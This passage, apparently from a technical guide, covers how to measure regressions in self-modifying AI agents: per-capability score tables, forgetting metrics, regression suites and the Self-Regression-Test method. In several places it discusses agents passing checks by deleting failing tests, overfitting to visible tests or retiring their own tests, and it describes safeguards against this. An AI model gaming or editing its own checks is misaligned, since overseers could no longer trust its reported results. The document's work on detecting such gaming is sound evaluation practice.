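Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so they can work without a known correct answer. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which adapts CheckList's input changes to large language models, notes that CheckList exposed problems with negation in commercial systems. But software that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, so these tests should be paired with minimum functionality tests. A checklist can also include safety behaviour, such as asking permission before deleting files.

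Liu and colleagues applied a similar idea to skills. They made variants of benchmark tasks by changing file paths and field names, swapping the data, or altering requirements that depend on one another. They then tested skills that had evolved on the original tasks. The mean score fell from 62.8 to 53.8 out of 100 for skills from SkillEvolver, and from 49.4 to 36.6 for skills from CoEvoSkills. Both sets of skills scored lower on all three kinds of variant. An edit that ties a skill more closely to familiar file names could likewise lower its scores on the variants without lowering its score on any of the original tasks.

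### How large a group should be

When an agent solves one more or one fewer task in a group of *n*, the group's score changes by 100/*n* percentage points. *Agentic Harness Engineering* by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), the paper that introduced AHE, shows this effect. They ran AHE for ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2, then tested the resulting harness, without further changes, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. The table converts their percentages into task counts. The "other" row is the total minus the seven repositories they list.

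| Repository | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after | Change in points | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django | 231 | 183 | 187 | +1.7 | 0.4 |
| sympy | 75 | 53 | 53 | 0 | 1.3 |
| sphinx-doc | 44 | 30 | 31 | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| matplotlib | 34 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 2.9 |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 30 | 28 | −6.3 | 3.1 |
| pydata | 22 | 17 | 16 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| astropy | 22 | 12 | 11 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
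| Other | 40 | 26 | 27 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| All | 500 | 376 | 378 | +0.4 | 0.2 |

The overall score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, while the score on scikit-learn fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, a net loss of only two tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute the falls in the three smallest repositories to variation between runs, which is plausible for changes of one or two tasks. The django score, by contrast, barely moves when the agent loses a task, and its net gain of four tasks could conceal dozens of losses.

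Broad groups can hide larger trade-offs too. On Terminal-Bench 2, Lin and colleagues added only AHE's long-term memory to the starting agent, which then scored 75.3% overall and 63.3% on the 30 hard tasks. The complete AHE harness scored higher overall, at 77.0%, but only 53.3% on the hard tasks, a difference equivalent to three tasks. They think several components were prompting the same final checks, which used up steps the agent needed on long tasks. The 55 medium tasks dominated the average that AHE was optimizing, so the lower score on hard tasks was difficult to see in it. The easy group, by contrast, has only four tasks, so when adding the memory alone lowered its score from 87.5% to 50.0%, the drop was equivalent to one and a half tasks.

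Small groups can also suggest losses where none exist. In one run of Trace Evolution Bench, an agent using the model GLM 5.3 solved 15 of the 40 office tasks at both the start and the end:

| Family | Tasks | Solved at start | Solved at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing files | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Short reports | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Checklists | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Checking data | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Restoring blocked access | 6 | 1 | 2 |
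| Drafting without publishing | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Three other families | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The agent had not changed, so the table's gains in two families and losses in four came entirely from variation between runs. The acceptance rule had rejected two proposed updates, and the agent then exceeded its token budget before it could propose a third. An average can hide real turnover of this kind, but distinguishing real losses from variation between runs takes repeated runs and a statistical test.

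Another limit, shown in the last row, is that a loss cannot be detected in a group of tasks where the agent never succeeds. On a separate set of 40 manufacturing tasks, an unchanged agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the 15 tasks in five of the 13 families. In the coding set, by contrast, all the test tasks belong to a single family, so there is no way to divide the score.

A practical approach is to set a minimum number of tasks per group before looking at any results. If one task should move a group's score by no more than five points, each group needs at least 20 tasks, so a benchmark of 200 tasks can support ten groups. Smaller categories can be merged for scoring, as long as the engineer keeps every task's individual result. Repeating the runs makes each task's result more reliable, but in a group of four, a task that the agent can no longer do still moves the score by up to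 25 points.

### One row per version, one column per capability

Once the groups are fixed, their scores fit into a table with a row for each version and a column for each capability. The format comes from continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks one after another. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) writes the table as a matrix *R*, where R(i, j) is the score on task *j* after the model has learned task *i*.

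In the following invented example, each version of an agent came from an edit aimed at one capability, starting with code repair and ending with spreadsheets. The scores are pass rates in percent.

| Version | Code repair | Web forms | Calendar | Spreadsheets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **70** | 40 | 50 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 80 | **65** | 45 | 30 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 75 | 60 | **70** | 35 | 60.0 |
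| 4 | 72 | 68 | 55 | **60** | 63.8 |

The average rises with every version. Backward transfer measures how later learning affected earlier tasks. It compares each capability's final score with its score just after the edit aimed at it, shown in bold, and averages the differences. With *T* versions,

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j = 1 to T − 1

= [(72 − 70) + (68 − 65) + (55 − 70)] / 3 = −3.3 points.

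Spreadsheets are left out because the edit aimed at them was the last one. The negative result means that later edits did net harm, but it understates the 15-point fall on calendar tasks because small gains elsewhere offset part of it. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) describes earlier work that splits backward transfer into forgetting and improvement. Doing this for each capability gives an average loss of 5.0 points and an average gain of 1.7.

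The same paper uses "backward transfer" for a different quantity, the plain average of all the scores below the bold diagonal, which is 68.3 in this example. Published backward transfer figures are comparable only if they use the same definition.

Backward transfer also misses the fall in code repair from 80 to 72, because it compares the final score with the 70 that version 1 achieved. The forgetting measure in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) uses the best earlier score instead:

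forgetting of capability j = max R(i, j) over earlier versions i − R(T, j).

This gives 80 − 72 = 8 for code repair, 65 − 68 = −3 for web forms and 70 − 55 = 15 for calendar tasks, an average of 6.7. The original measure leaves out the newest task, which makes sense for a model that has only just learned it. A self-modifying agent usually has some ability in every column from the start, so an engineer might want to include them all. But spreadsheets would then contribute 35 − 60 = −25, lowering the average to −1.3, which would suggest no forgetting at all. It is better to report each column separately and, if an average is needed, to average only the losses.

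The choice of baseline matters in real systems. DGM's final version scored 14.3 points higher on the fixed Gomoku positions than its original, but 7.5 points lower than its best version, which scored 70.5%. The next two versions on the main line after the best one lost 132 positions in total and gained none. Comparing the final version only with the original would not reveal any of this decline.

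Using the best earlier score as the baseline can overstate forgetting, because the highest of several noisy scores is often partly luck. On the coding tasks in Trace Evolution Bench, an unchanged DeepSeek agent scored 67.5%, 67.5%, 65.0% and 60.0% in successive evaluations. The forgetting measure would show a loss of 7.5 points, even though the agent could not have forgotten anything. Rerunning the best earlier version alongside the current one gives a fairer comparison.

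*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) also objects that a difference in accuracy cannot distinguish forgetting from confusion. Similarly, an agent's score can fall when it keeps an ability but chooses the wrong skill or returns its answer in the wrong form. The engineer needs records beyond the table to find out why a score fell.

### Why pass rate and Pass@k can disagree

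The scores in the table can be pass rates or Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Suppose the old and new versions of an agent attempt each of two tasks eight times. The old version succeeds four times on the first task and once on the second, so its pass rate is 5/16, or 31%, and its Pass@8 is 100%. The new version always succeeds on the first task and never on the second, so its pass rate rises to 50% but its Pass@8 falls to 50%.

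This happened with four of Wang and colleagues' sixteen modified agents. One was the Codex agent that Hyperagents modified on Terminal-Bench 2, which was ahead of its starting agent for one or two attempts and behind for four or eight:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 69.7% | 80.9% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Modified agent | 71.9% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 86.5% |

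Pass rate is the better guide for a user who gets one attempt, such as a bank customer. Pass@k suits work in which the agent can try repeatedly and the results are reliably checked. If pass rate falls but Pass@k does not, the agent can still do the tasks, though less consistently, whereas a fall in Pass@k may mean that it can no longer do some of them. A high Pass@k can be misleading when guessing works, since random answers to a four-option question would be right at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time.

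Some users need an agent that succeeds every time, which neither measure captures. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks that an agent solves in all three of its runs. In one comparison, they used the SkillLearn method to revise skills based on either test-failure reports or more detailed diagnostics. Diagnostics led to a lower pass rate than test-failure reports (39.2% against 43.4%) and fewer tasks solved at least once (54.1% against 60.7%), but slightly more tasks solved in all three runs (25.1% against 24.0%). Saving the result of every run lets an engineer calculate all three figures later.

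### Cost, time and format errors

An edit can raise an agent's success rate by making the agent spend more. Eleven of Wang and colleagues' agents had a higher pass rate than their starting agent, and eight of those cost more per run. A more expensive agent can still be better value. On banking tasks with MiniSWE, AHE raised the cost of a run from $0.78 to $0.89, but four runs of the modified agent solved 56.7% of the tasks at least once for about $3.56 per task. The starting agent needed eight runs and $6.23 per task to reach 54.6%. A-Evolve with Codex on Terminal-Bench 2 raised the cost of a run from $0.89 to $1.03 and lowered the pass rate by two points.

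Time affects the success rate because most tests count an unfinished run as a failure. AHE improved the starting agent by 7.3 points at the reasoning setting used during modification, but by only 2.3 points at a higher setting. Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to more runs exceeding the time limit at the higher setting. In Trace Evolution Bench's coding tasks, every failure came from reaching the 12-step limit. A lower score there could mean that the agent had become slower without losing the ability to write the code.

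Format errors are failures to follow the rules for a valid answer. One of Wang and colleagues' programming tasks required a single source file. The starting agent passed one of eight runs, and in the failed run the researchers examined, it had left test files beside its solution. After Hyperagents modified the agent, it left only the required file and passed all eight runs.

The Gomoku study shows how to separate such errors from the ability itself. A third system, Reflexion, writes notes on past games and includes them in the model's prompt. Since an illegal move always fails, Ban and colleagues split the pass rate into two factors:

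pass rate = share of legal moves × pass rate among legal moves.

Without notes, the model made a legal move in 49.8% of positions, and 16.0% of those moves were good, for an overall pass rate of 8.0%. With one set of notes, the figures were 83.5% and 12.3%, for a pass rate of 10.3%. The overall rate rose because the model made fewer illegal moves, so tracking that rate alone would have hidden the drop in the share of legal moves that were good. Harder positions among the newly legal moves can't fully explain this drop, because the model also passed 19 fewer of the positions where it moved legally both with and without the notes.

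### A minimal tracking record

A useful record begins with what the engineer would need to repeat the test: the version and its parent, the edit, the model and its settings, the task set, the grader and any limits on time or cost. For version 4 in the invented example, it might say that the parent is version 3, that the edit added a spreadsheet skill, and that the agent attempted 20 tasks per capability five times each. The results could then look like this:

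| | Code repair | Web forms | Calendar | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 72% | 68% | 55% | 60% |
| Best earlier pass rate (version) | 80% (2) | 65% (2) | 70% (3) | 35% (3) |
| Tasks solved at least once, of 20 | 17 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| Tasks gained and lost since version 3 | 0 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 5 | 6 and 1 |
| Mean cost per run | $0.42 | $0.31 | $0.18 | $0.55 |
| Mean time per run | 6 min | 4 min | 2 min | 7 min |
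| Failures: wrong result | 21 | 28 | 17 | 31 |
| Failures: out of time | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Failures: invalid format | 2 | 1 | 25 | 1 |

Calendar tasks account for the largest loss, and 25 of their 45 failed runs ended in an invalid format. The new spreadsheet skill may have changed how the agent writes dates, which would probably be easier to repair than a lost ability to plan schedules. To check, the engineer would need the full logs of each run, so the tracking record should include their location.

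## Building and maintaining a regression suite from solved problems

Engineers can build a regression suite from the same logs that help them trace a lost ability, because those logs record which problems the system has solved and how. The suite tests only what the system could already do, so any failure is a reason to look closely at the latest edit.

### Successive changes without a shared suite

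*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives an idea of what happens when nobody reruns old tests. The researchers gave five coding systems, each running on two language models, 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Every system made the second and third changes twice, starting once from the human developers' code and once from its own. Hidden tests checked the new change and all the earlier ones. The agents were modifying ordinary software, but an agent that keeps editing its own harness is in much the same position.

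The most successful combination of system and model got through all three changes with every test passing in 24% of the sequences, and the least successful never did. This is weak evidence of regressions, because the agents often failed at the new task itself. Even the most successful combination solved only 52% of the first tasks. Comparing the two starting points gives better evidence. Agents that started from the developers' code finished the new task with all earlier tests passing in 33.6% of 1,996 cases, compared with 19.6% when they started from their own code.

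Nearly all of that gap came from failures the agents inherited. In 68% of cases, the agent's code already failed an earlier test before the new task, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the agent's code initially passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well starting from it as from the developers' code (56.6% against 54.3%). Not every inherited failure was a lost ability, since in 28% of them the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

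One agent had to write a function that reads a software patch from a string. Its version dropped the line endings and failed the hidden tests. On the next task, the agent found its own faulty code, reused the same logic and failed again. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests from earlier tasks before finishing a change. They did not try this, but a fault is probably easiest to fix before other code depends on it.

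### Choosing which problems to keep

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates tests of abilities an agent is still acquiring, most of which it should fail at first, from regression tests, nearly all of which it should pass. Once the agent reliably passes a test of a new ability, that test can move into the regression suite. The guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

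Each task's pass rate has to be close to 100% because small failure rates add up. If an agent solves each of 40 tasks 98% of the time, it has a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance of passing all 40 in a single run. At 90% per task, the chance is 1.5%, so the suite would raise an alarm after almost every edit, including harmless ones. Tasks the agent solves less reliably are more useful in the tracking table, where repeated runs can show a change in the pass rate.

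Each problem also needs a known solution that passes all its checks, which proves that the task is possible and that the checks work. Anthropic warns that when a capable agent fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. For example, a test may look for a file at a location that wasn't given in the instructions. Problems taken from successful runs already have a solution, but an engineer should still confirm that it was right.

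A regression suite should include abilities that the next edit is not supposed to change. Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Under Change*, built a benchmark around changes in an agent's surroundings, such as a renamed tool argument or a new company policy. The benchmark pairs each change with affected tasks, which require the agent to update a skill, and protected tasks, whose requirements stay the same. An update succeeds only if the agent passes all tasks of both types, follows the new rules and delivers the required files or records. A timeout or an unreadable result does not count as a pass. Keeping the old skill is safe for the protected tasks, but the update fails if the affected tasks still fail. Suppose an airline cuts the limit on passengers per order from five to one but allows separate orders. The updated agent must then book a family of three with three orders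 instead of refusing the request.

Yuan and colleagues also ran four sequences of 16 updates to see how long errors last. A method that rewrote the skill's entire stored state each time had the correct state after 56 of the 64 updates. All eight failures came from one wrong field, which appeared at step 8 of one sequence and remained through step 15. The error was also saved in a version intended for rollbacks. Checking only what each update was meant to change would have missed it. A second method, which edited only the relevant fields and then checked and repaired them, was correct after all 64 updates. The test was easy in one respect, because the published rules fully determined the correct state and a simple program could compute it without a language model. The comparison also covered stored fields, and a correct field does not guarantee a correct result. In a separate check, an agent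 made the right database changes but told the customer the wrong amount of savings.

### Storing the input, environment and checker

To repeat a solved problem, an engineer needs the original request, the environment as it was before the agent started work, and the program that checks the result. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* shows how this might look for a coding agent at an insurance company. One file holds the version of the company's code from just before the original task, the instruction to add logging to a claims page, the folders the agent may change, and five checks. Whenever somebody edits the agent's configuration, a script restores the old code, adds the new configuration and gives the agent the same instruction.

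If the environment includes outside services, the engineer may have to record their responses too. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves the input and output each time an agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A test can then replay some of these outputs from the record and run the rest live. In one example, a customer wants to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the agent's trading tool treats the dollar amount as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. To test a repaired version of the tool, the engineer replays the model's original request and runs the repaired version on it.

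Replaying the tool's response as well would make the test useless, because the recording would contain the same bad trade whatever the new code did. In six such incidents, tests that replayed everything failed the faulty tool, the repaired tool and a harmless edit alike, while tests that ran the tool live failed only the faulty one. A test of a prompt edit likewise has to call the model again, since a recorded answer comes from the old prompt.

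A single recorded input runs only a small part of the code. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and their tests detected 51. No test built from the same recordings could have detected 110 of the others, because those changes either were in code the input never reached or did not affect the decision on that input. The remaining 31 affected only outputs that the tests deliberately ignored. None of the undetected changes let the original unsafe action through. The experiment used simple stand-ins for the language models, so it does not show how well replay works with a real model.

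Restoring the environment before every test can also hide faults. Self-Regression-Test, Yi and colleagues' method of giving each skill its own suite, resets the environment this way. It missed 34% of the harmful edits that left unwanted data behind between calls and 47% of edits that triggered an irreversible action, such as sending a message before checking it.

### Checks on outcomes, steps and forbidden behaviour

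A test that checks only the outcome, such as the final answer or the state of a database, can miss a lost capability, because an edit can leave the outcome unchanged and still remove something that other tasks need. Yi and colleagues give the example of a skill that searches for passages of text, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. An edit installs a better ranking method but drops the deduplication step. When a search returns no duplicates, the old and new versions give the same answer.

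| Check | What it requires in this example | Result for the edited skill |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The answer has the same meaning as the verified one | Passes if the search returned no duplicates |
| Steps | The skill removes duplicates before ranking | Fails on a search with many duplicates |
| Forbidden behaviour | No passage appears twice among the top results | Fails on a search with many duplicates |

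The new ranking method is worth keeping, so the best response is to leave it in place and restore the missing deduplication step. Self-Regression-Test does this by sending the failed check to the component that proposed the edit.

The insurance example shows why forbidden behaviour should have its own check. Someone shortens the agent's standing instructions and deletes a line against logging the contents of customer records. The line looks redundant because a script already looks for fields marked as personal data. The agent then logs an unmarked free-text field that contains a customer's name and phone number. Its code passes the functional tests and the personal-data script, and fails only the check against logging whole responses. Another of the five checks forbids removing lines from existing tests, so the agent cannot pass by deleting whatever it fails.

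Checks on steps are stricter and can block real improvements. If a new search tool removes duplicates itself, a check that requires a separate deduplication step will wrongly reject it. An engineer should require a step only when leaving it out would cause harm on other inputs. Outcome checks can also be too strict. Yi and colleagues found that their method wrongly rejected 10% of harmless tool replacements, typically because the output had a different format.

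Their experiments support using all three types. With outcome checks alone, Self-Regression-Test missed 20% of a set of harmful edits, while the full method missed 11%. In a separate run, removing the checks on forbidden behaviour increased the loss of accuracy on old tasks from 7.3 to 11.4 points. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, also checks the order of an agent's steps. It caught all 30 planted faults and accepted all 25 sound cases, but its developers wrote the cases themselves, so this is weak evidence about faults that arise in practice.

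A program can compare numbers and file contents, but comparing the meaning of two free-text answers usually requires a language model. Yi and colleagues take a majority vote of five model judges. A panel drawn from three model families agreed with human reviewers 86% of the time, compared with 79% to 81% for a single judge. Using different models to write the tests and run the agent also helps. For all five models they tried, the method worked least well when the same model did both, probably because it had the same blind spots in each role.

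### Testing the tests

A test that never fails provides no protection, so an engineer should check that it fails when it ought to. Pan and colleagues kept a test only if it failed on the code before the developers' change and passed afterwards. Yuan and colleagues inserted 48 faults into the protected parts of their tasks. Their checks caught all 48 and passed 48 matching runs that had no inserted fault.

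A test suite's mutation score is the share of small, deliberate faults in a program that make at least one test fail. A suite can run every line of a program and still have a low mutation score if it barely checks the results. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used both line coverage and mutation score to generate suites for eight parts of a small coding agent's harness. They then had a language model rewrite each part many times, sometimes preserving its behaviour and sometimes changing it.

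The generated suites, which Cheng and colleagues optimised for detecting faults, rejected 130 of the 217 rewrites that changed behaviour (59.9%) and missed the other 87. The code's original tests rejected 55 (25.3%). Both checked that each part did its main job, but the generated suites also checked details such as separators and default values. The generated suites wrongly rejected 10 of the 253 rewrites that preserved behaviour, while the original tests rejected none. The generated suites' detection rate ranged from 95% for the code that merges settings to 41% for the code that marks which parts of a prompt to reuse.

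### Varying the input and hiding some tests

If a test always uses the same wording, an edit can pass it by handling only that wording. To prevent this, the engineer can rephrase the request, change names and file paths, or reorder independent items, as long as the required behaviour stays the same. These details can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of skills that scored lower once researchers changed file paths and field names.

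Yi and colleagues measured the effect in 300 attempted updates. For each behaviour, they showed the system one version of the request and withheld three rewordings and ten old tasks. They compared their method with a simple suite that reruns recorded inputs and checks that each output exactly matches the recorded one.

| Suite | Pass rate on visible tests | Pass rate on hidden rewordings |
|---|---|---|
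| Exact recorded outputs | 97.2% | 71.0% |
| Self-Regression-Test without rewording | 95.6% | 81.7% |
| Self-Regression-Test | 96.1% | 90.3% |

The exact-match suite has the best visible score but by far the worst score on the hidden tests, so an engineer without the hidden tests would have picked the wrong suite.

An agent cannot repair a failure it does not know about, so hiding tests limits what it can fix. A sensible compromise is to use most of the suite for repairs and reserve the rest for a final check. With 40 tests, for example, 30 could give the agent feedback and 10 could stay hidden. The agent should not be able to read or edit the hidden ones. Anthropic deletes the test files from the agent's working copy and grades the result with a separate copy made before the run.

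The visible tests gradually become less informative as their feedback is used to guide repairs. In Self-Regression-Test, versions accepted without repair passed 91.0% of the hidden tests, while those that needed three repairs passed 85.4%. Copying the expected answers does not seem to be the main cause. When Yi and colleagues removed those answers from the feedback, the overall hidden pass rate fell only from 90.3% to 88.6%.

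### Self-Regression-Test: commit, repair or reject

Self-Regression-Test combines these steps for agents that rewrite a library of skills while their model stays fixed. For each skill, it saves up to 64 past runs, both successful and failed, chosen at random from all the runs that used the skill. A language model turns them into eight tests. The verified answers of successful runs supply the outcome checks, the failed runs supply the forbidden behaviour, and the model labels each test as critical or as a warning. When the agent proposes an edit to a skill, the procedure is as follows:

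1. Run the edited skill on all eight tests.
2. If it passes them all, commit the edit, so that the new version replaces the old one.
3. If it fails more than half of the suite on critical tests, reject the edit and keep the old version. With eight tests, this means at least five critical failures.
4. Otherwise, return each failed input with the expected behaviour and what actually happened, and ask for a repair.
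5. Run the repaired skill on the same eight tests. Reject it if it still fails after three repairs.

Committing an edit therefore requires a perfect score, and the threshold in step 3 only determines whether a repair is worth trying. Two skills can merge only if the result passes both of their suites. The agent can delete a skill only if the remaining library still passes the deleted skill's tests. New skills, which made up 18% of proposals, have no history to test, so they skip the check and go straight into the library.

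Yi and colleagues combined the method with four existing ways of evolving skills and ran each on three benchmarks. After up to 1,000 rounds, they measured accuracy on old tasks kept out of the suites and on the new tasks that had prompted the edits. The table gives averages over the four ways of evolving skills.

| Benchmark | Old tasks, without suites | Old tasks, with suites | New tasks, without suites | New tasks, with suites |
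|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong AgentBench | 49.2% | 59.9% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| SealQA | 23.3% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 38.6% |
| OfficeQA Pro | 55.4% | 63.9% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

In the twelve individual comparisons, accuracy with the suites was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher on old tasks and 0.8 to 1.5 points lower on new ones than without them. The suites did not prevent forgetting. In the setting where they helped most, accuracy on old tasks fell from 66.3% to 59.0% with suites and to 47.6% without them. The safeguard that Yu and colleagues tested, which limits how much a skill can change, did almost as well on old tasks at its strictest setting, losing 7.9 points compared with 7.3 for the suites. But it reduced accuracy on new tasks to 49.1%, compared with 60.9% for Self-Regression-Test.

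The repair loop explains about a quarter of that difference in new learning. Across six settings, the method committed 75.3% of edits at once, sent 16.9% for repair and immediately rejected 7.8%. About three quarters of the repairs succeeded, so the total rejection rate was

7.8% + 16.9% × (1 − 0.754) ≈ 12.0%.

In one setting, turning repairs off raised the rejection rate from 14% to 29%. Losses on old tasks barely changed, going from 7.3 to 7.6 points, but accuracy on new tasks fell by 3.2 points. The repairs mainly let through useful edits that the suite would otherwise have blocked.

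The tests must stay the same during a repair. With a frozen suite, 9% of the versions accepted after repair had got worse on the withheld old tasks. The figure was 13% when the system wrote new tests from past runs at each attempt, and 24% when it wrote them with the edited skill in view. A faulty edit has more chances to pass if the tests keep changing, and tests based on the edit may encode its faults as intended behaviour. Among all accepted versions, including those that needed no repair, the difference was smaller, at 6.0% against 8.9%.

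Keeping tests from one edit to the next takes less running time than writing new ones and gives about the same protection. With the stored suite, the system lost 7.3 points on old tasks, and the checks added 14.0% to the running time. When it instead wrote eight new tests for every update, it lost 7.1 points, but the checks added 23.1%. When limited to the same running time as the stored suite, it could write only four new tests per update and lost 8.9 points.

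Yi and colleagues also tested the method's decisions directly on 300 harmful and 300 harmless edits. It missed 11% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless ones. The hardest harmful edits to detect were those that made a skill too narrow, such as by making it work only for the customer whose request had prompted the edit. The test suites also helped human reviewers. Eighteen graduate students judged 54.8% of edits correctly from the changed text alone, and 84.6% when they also saw the suite.

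The results were weaker on changes that people had made to a public library of agent skills. Of 204 past changes, 23 later needed a fix for behaviour that used to work. The method would have rejected seven of these, accepted four after a repair, and committed the other 12, more than half, unchanged. The changes it rejected were much riskier than average, with 7 of 16 needing a later fix. Some of the changes it accepted may also have caused damage that nobody reported.

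### The coverage bound

Since a suite protects only what it tests, Yi and colleagues derive a limit on the possible damage from suite coverage, the share of earlier working behaviour that the suite tests. Take *n* old tasks that depend on one skill and score each between 0 and 1. Let *d* be a task's score before an edit minus its score afterwards, so that a positive *d* is a loss. Suppose the suite covers *c* of the tasks, and that passing the suite guarantees that none of these gets worse. After an accepted edit,

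- each covered task has d ≤ 0;
- each uncovered task has d ≤ 1, because it cannot lose more than its whole score.

Adding these up and dividing by *n* gives

average loss ≤ (c × 0 + (n − c) × 1) / n = 1 − c/n = 1 − suite coverage.

If 50 old tasks depend on a skill and the suite covers 43 of them, coverage is 0.86. The seven uncovered tasks could all fail after the edit, so the average loss is at most 7/50, or 14 points.

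This bound is loose. Measured coverage ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, depending on how often the system updated its tests, so the bound allows losses of 29 points at the lowest coverage and 11 at the highest. The actual losses were 10.6 and 6.9 points. With no suites at all, the agent lost 18.7 points over 1,000 rounds on the same benchmark, so a guarantee of at most 29 points is of little practical use, although the comparison is rough because the bound applies to one edit of one skill.

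The guarantee for covered tasks is also a strong assumption. Yi and colleagues count a task as covered if it belongs to the same group of similar behaviours as at least one test. Passing a test does not ensure success on every similar task. In practice, a covered task got worse after 4.0% of accepted edits and an uncovered task after 18%. With 86% of tasks covered, the average share of tasks that got worse was

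0.86 × 4.0% + 0.14 × 18% ≈ 3.4% + 2.5% = 5.9%.

More than half of the damage (58%) therefore fell on tasks that, under the assumption, could not get worse. If a covered task can still fail with probability ε, the bound on the expected loss becomes

1 − coverage + ε × coverage.

Yi and colleagues estimate ε at 2.5% for checks that a program can decide and 7% for those that need model judges. At a coverage of 0.86, the limit rises from 14 points to about 16 for program-decided checks and about 20 for model-judged ones.

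The bound also assumes the agent changes one skill at a time. Yi and colleagues tested 180 cases in which the agent edited two skills that relied on the same code. Although each edit went through its own skill's suite, at least one skill broke in 28.8% of cases. An extra test of the shared code after both edits reduced this to 18.4%. Finally, the bound gives every old task the same weight, so a coverage of 0.98 would still allow an edit to destroy the one ability in fifty that matters most to a user.

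### Refreshing and retiring tests

A suite loses coverage as people start using a system for different things. Self-Regression-Test therefore refreshes its tests every 50 rounds:

1. Wait until no edit is being tested or repaired.
2. Write new tests from runs of the currently accepted version.
3. Run them on that version and discard any that fail.
4. If two tests contradict each other, keep the critical one, or else the one verified more recently. Suspend them if neither rule settles the matter.
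5. Mark the tests that drop out as replaced, but keep them on record so that an engineer can reconstruct earlier decisions.

Step 3 stops a faulty new test from flagging working behaviour as an error, but it can also hide a lost ability. If an earlier edit destroyed an ability without failing a test, any new test of that ability will fail on the accepted version, and the refresh will discard the test. To detect such losses, an engineer needs a separate set of old tasks that no refresh can alter, like the one Yi and colleagues used to measure accuracy.

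They compared several ways of maintaining the suite on one benchmark:

| Maintenance | Coverage | Loss on old tasks (points) | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the tests | 0.71 | 10.6 | 11.2% |
| Only add tests | 0.81 | 8.5 | 12.6% |
| Refresh every 10 rounds | 0.83 | 8.0 | 12.9% |
| Refresh every 50 rounds | 0.86 | 7.3 | 14.0% |
| Refresh after every update | 0.89 | 6.9 | 23.5% |

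Refreshing every 10 rounds produced less coverage and took less running time than refreshing every 50, which is hard to explain, so the exact interval probably matters less than the table suggests. The difference between never changing the tests and refreshing them regularly is clearer. But a refresh can drop tests of abilities that the agent has not used lately. By the end, the suites covered only 78% of the behaviours they had protected at the start. Carrying the critical tests over from one refresh to the next raised this to 91% and added just 0.6 points of running time.

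Some tests should be removed because the requirements have changed. When Pan and colleagues prepared their sequences of coding tasks, they removed an old test if the developers had later changed the behaviour it checked on purpose. This affected six of the 100 final tasks. In Self-Regression-Test, a test removed for this reason must be replaced with one that checks the new behaviour, so coverage does not shrink unnoticed. A recording can also go out of date when the program around it changes. *Chronicle* reports an error if the new code calls a recorded component more or fewer times than before, so the engineer knows to make a new recording. It does not detect a change if only the order of the calls is different.

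Other tests were wrong from the beginning. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the test marked it as a failure. A wrong test can also protect a bug. Yi and colleagues planted faulty outputs as verified history for 60 skills and then proposed correct fixes. The suites blocked 31% of the fixes, and in 9% of cases the repair loop restored the bug. They then added a rule that retires an outcome test when the edited skill contradicts it but matches the independently confirmed answer. The share of blocked fixes fell to 8%, while the share of harmful edits the suites missed rose only from 11% to 12%. The rule needs a trusted answer from outside the system's own history, and one may not be available in everyday use.

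Engineers should record a reason whenever they remove a test from the suite. A failing test may be out of date, or it may have detected the regression it was written to catch, and deleting it makes the suite pass in either case. For the same reason, the agent that proposed an edit should not decide which tests to retire.

### Suite growth and cost

A suite that gains a test for every solved problem and every incident soon becomes expensive. Suppose it holds 40 tasks, and the agent attempts each three times after every edit. In the banking experiments described earlier, the starting agent cost $0.78 a run. At that price, checking one edit costs about $94, and checking a hundred costs $9,360. With 400 tasks, checking a hundred edits would cost almost $94,000.

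Self-Regression-Test reduces the number of tests to run by tying each test to a skill. A library of 400 skills with eight tests each has 3,200 tests, but an edit to one skill requires only eight of them. Yi and colleagues increased the library from 10 to 400 skills on one benchmark. The added running time rose from 13.2% to 15.6% when they refreshed only the suites of skills with new runs, compared with 13.4% to 27.6% when they refreshed every suite. Running fewer tests depends on knowing which ones an edit could affect, which is harder when the edit changes the prompt or code that all the skills share.

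Adding more tests per skill soon stops helping much. With twelve tests instead of eight, the method missed 9% of the edits that made a skill too narrow, down from 14%, but combined accuracy on old and new tasks did not improve. Saving more past runs also had diminishing returns. Increasing the number from 8 to 64 per skill reduced the loss on old tasks from 10.4 to 7.3 points, and doubling it to 128 reduced the loss by only another 0.1 points.

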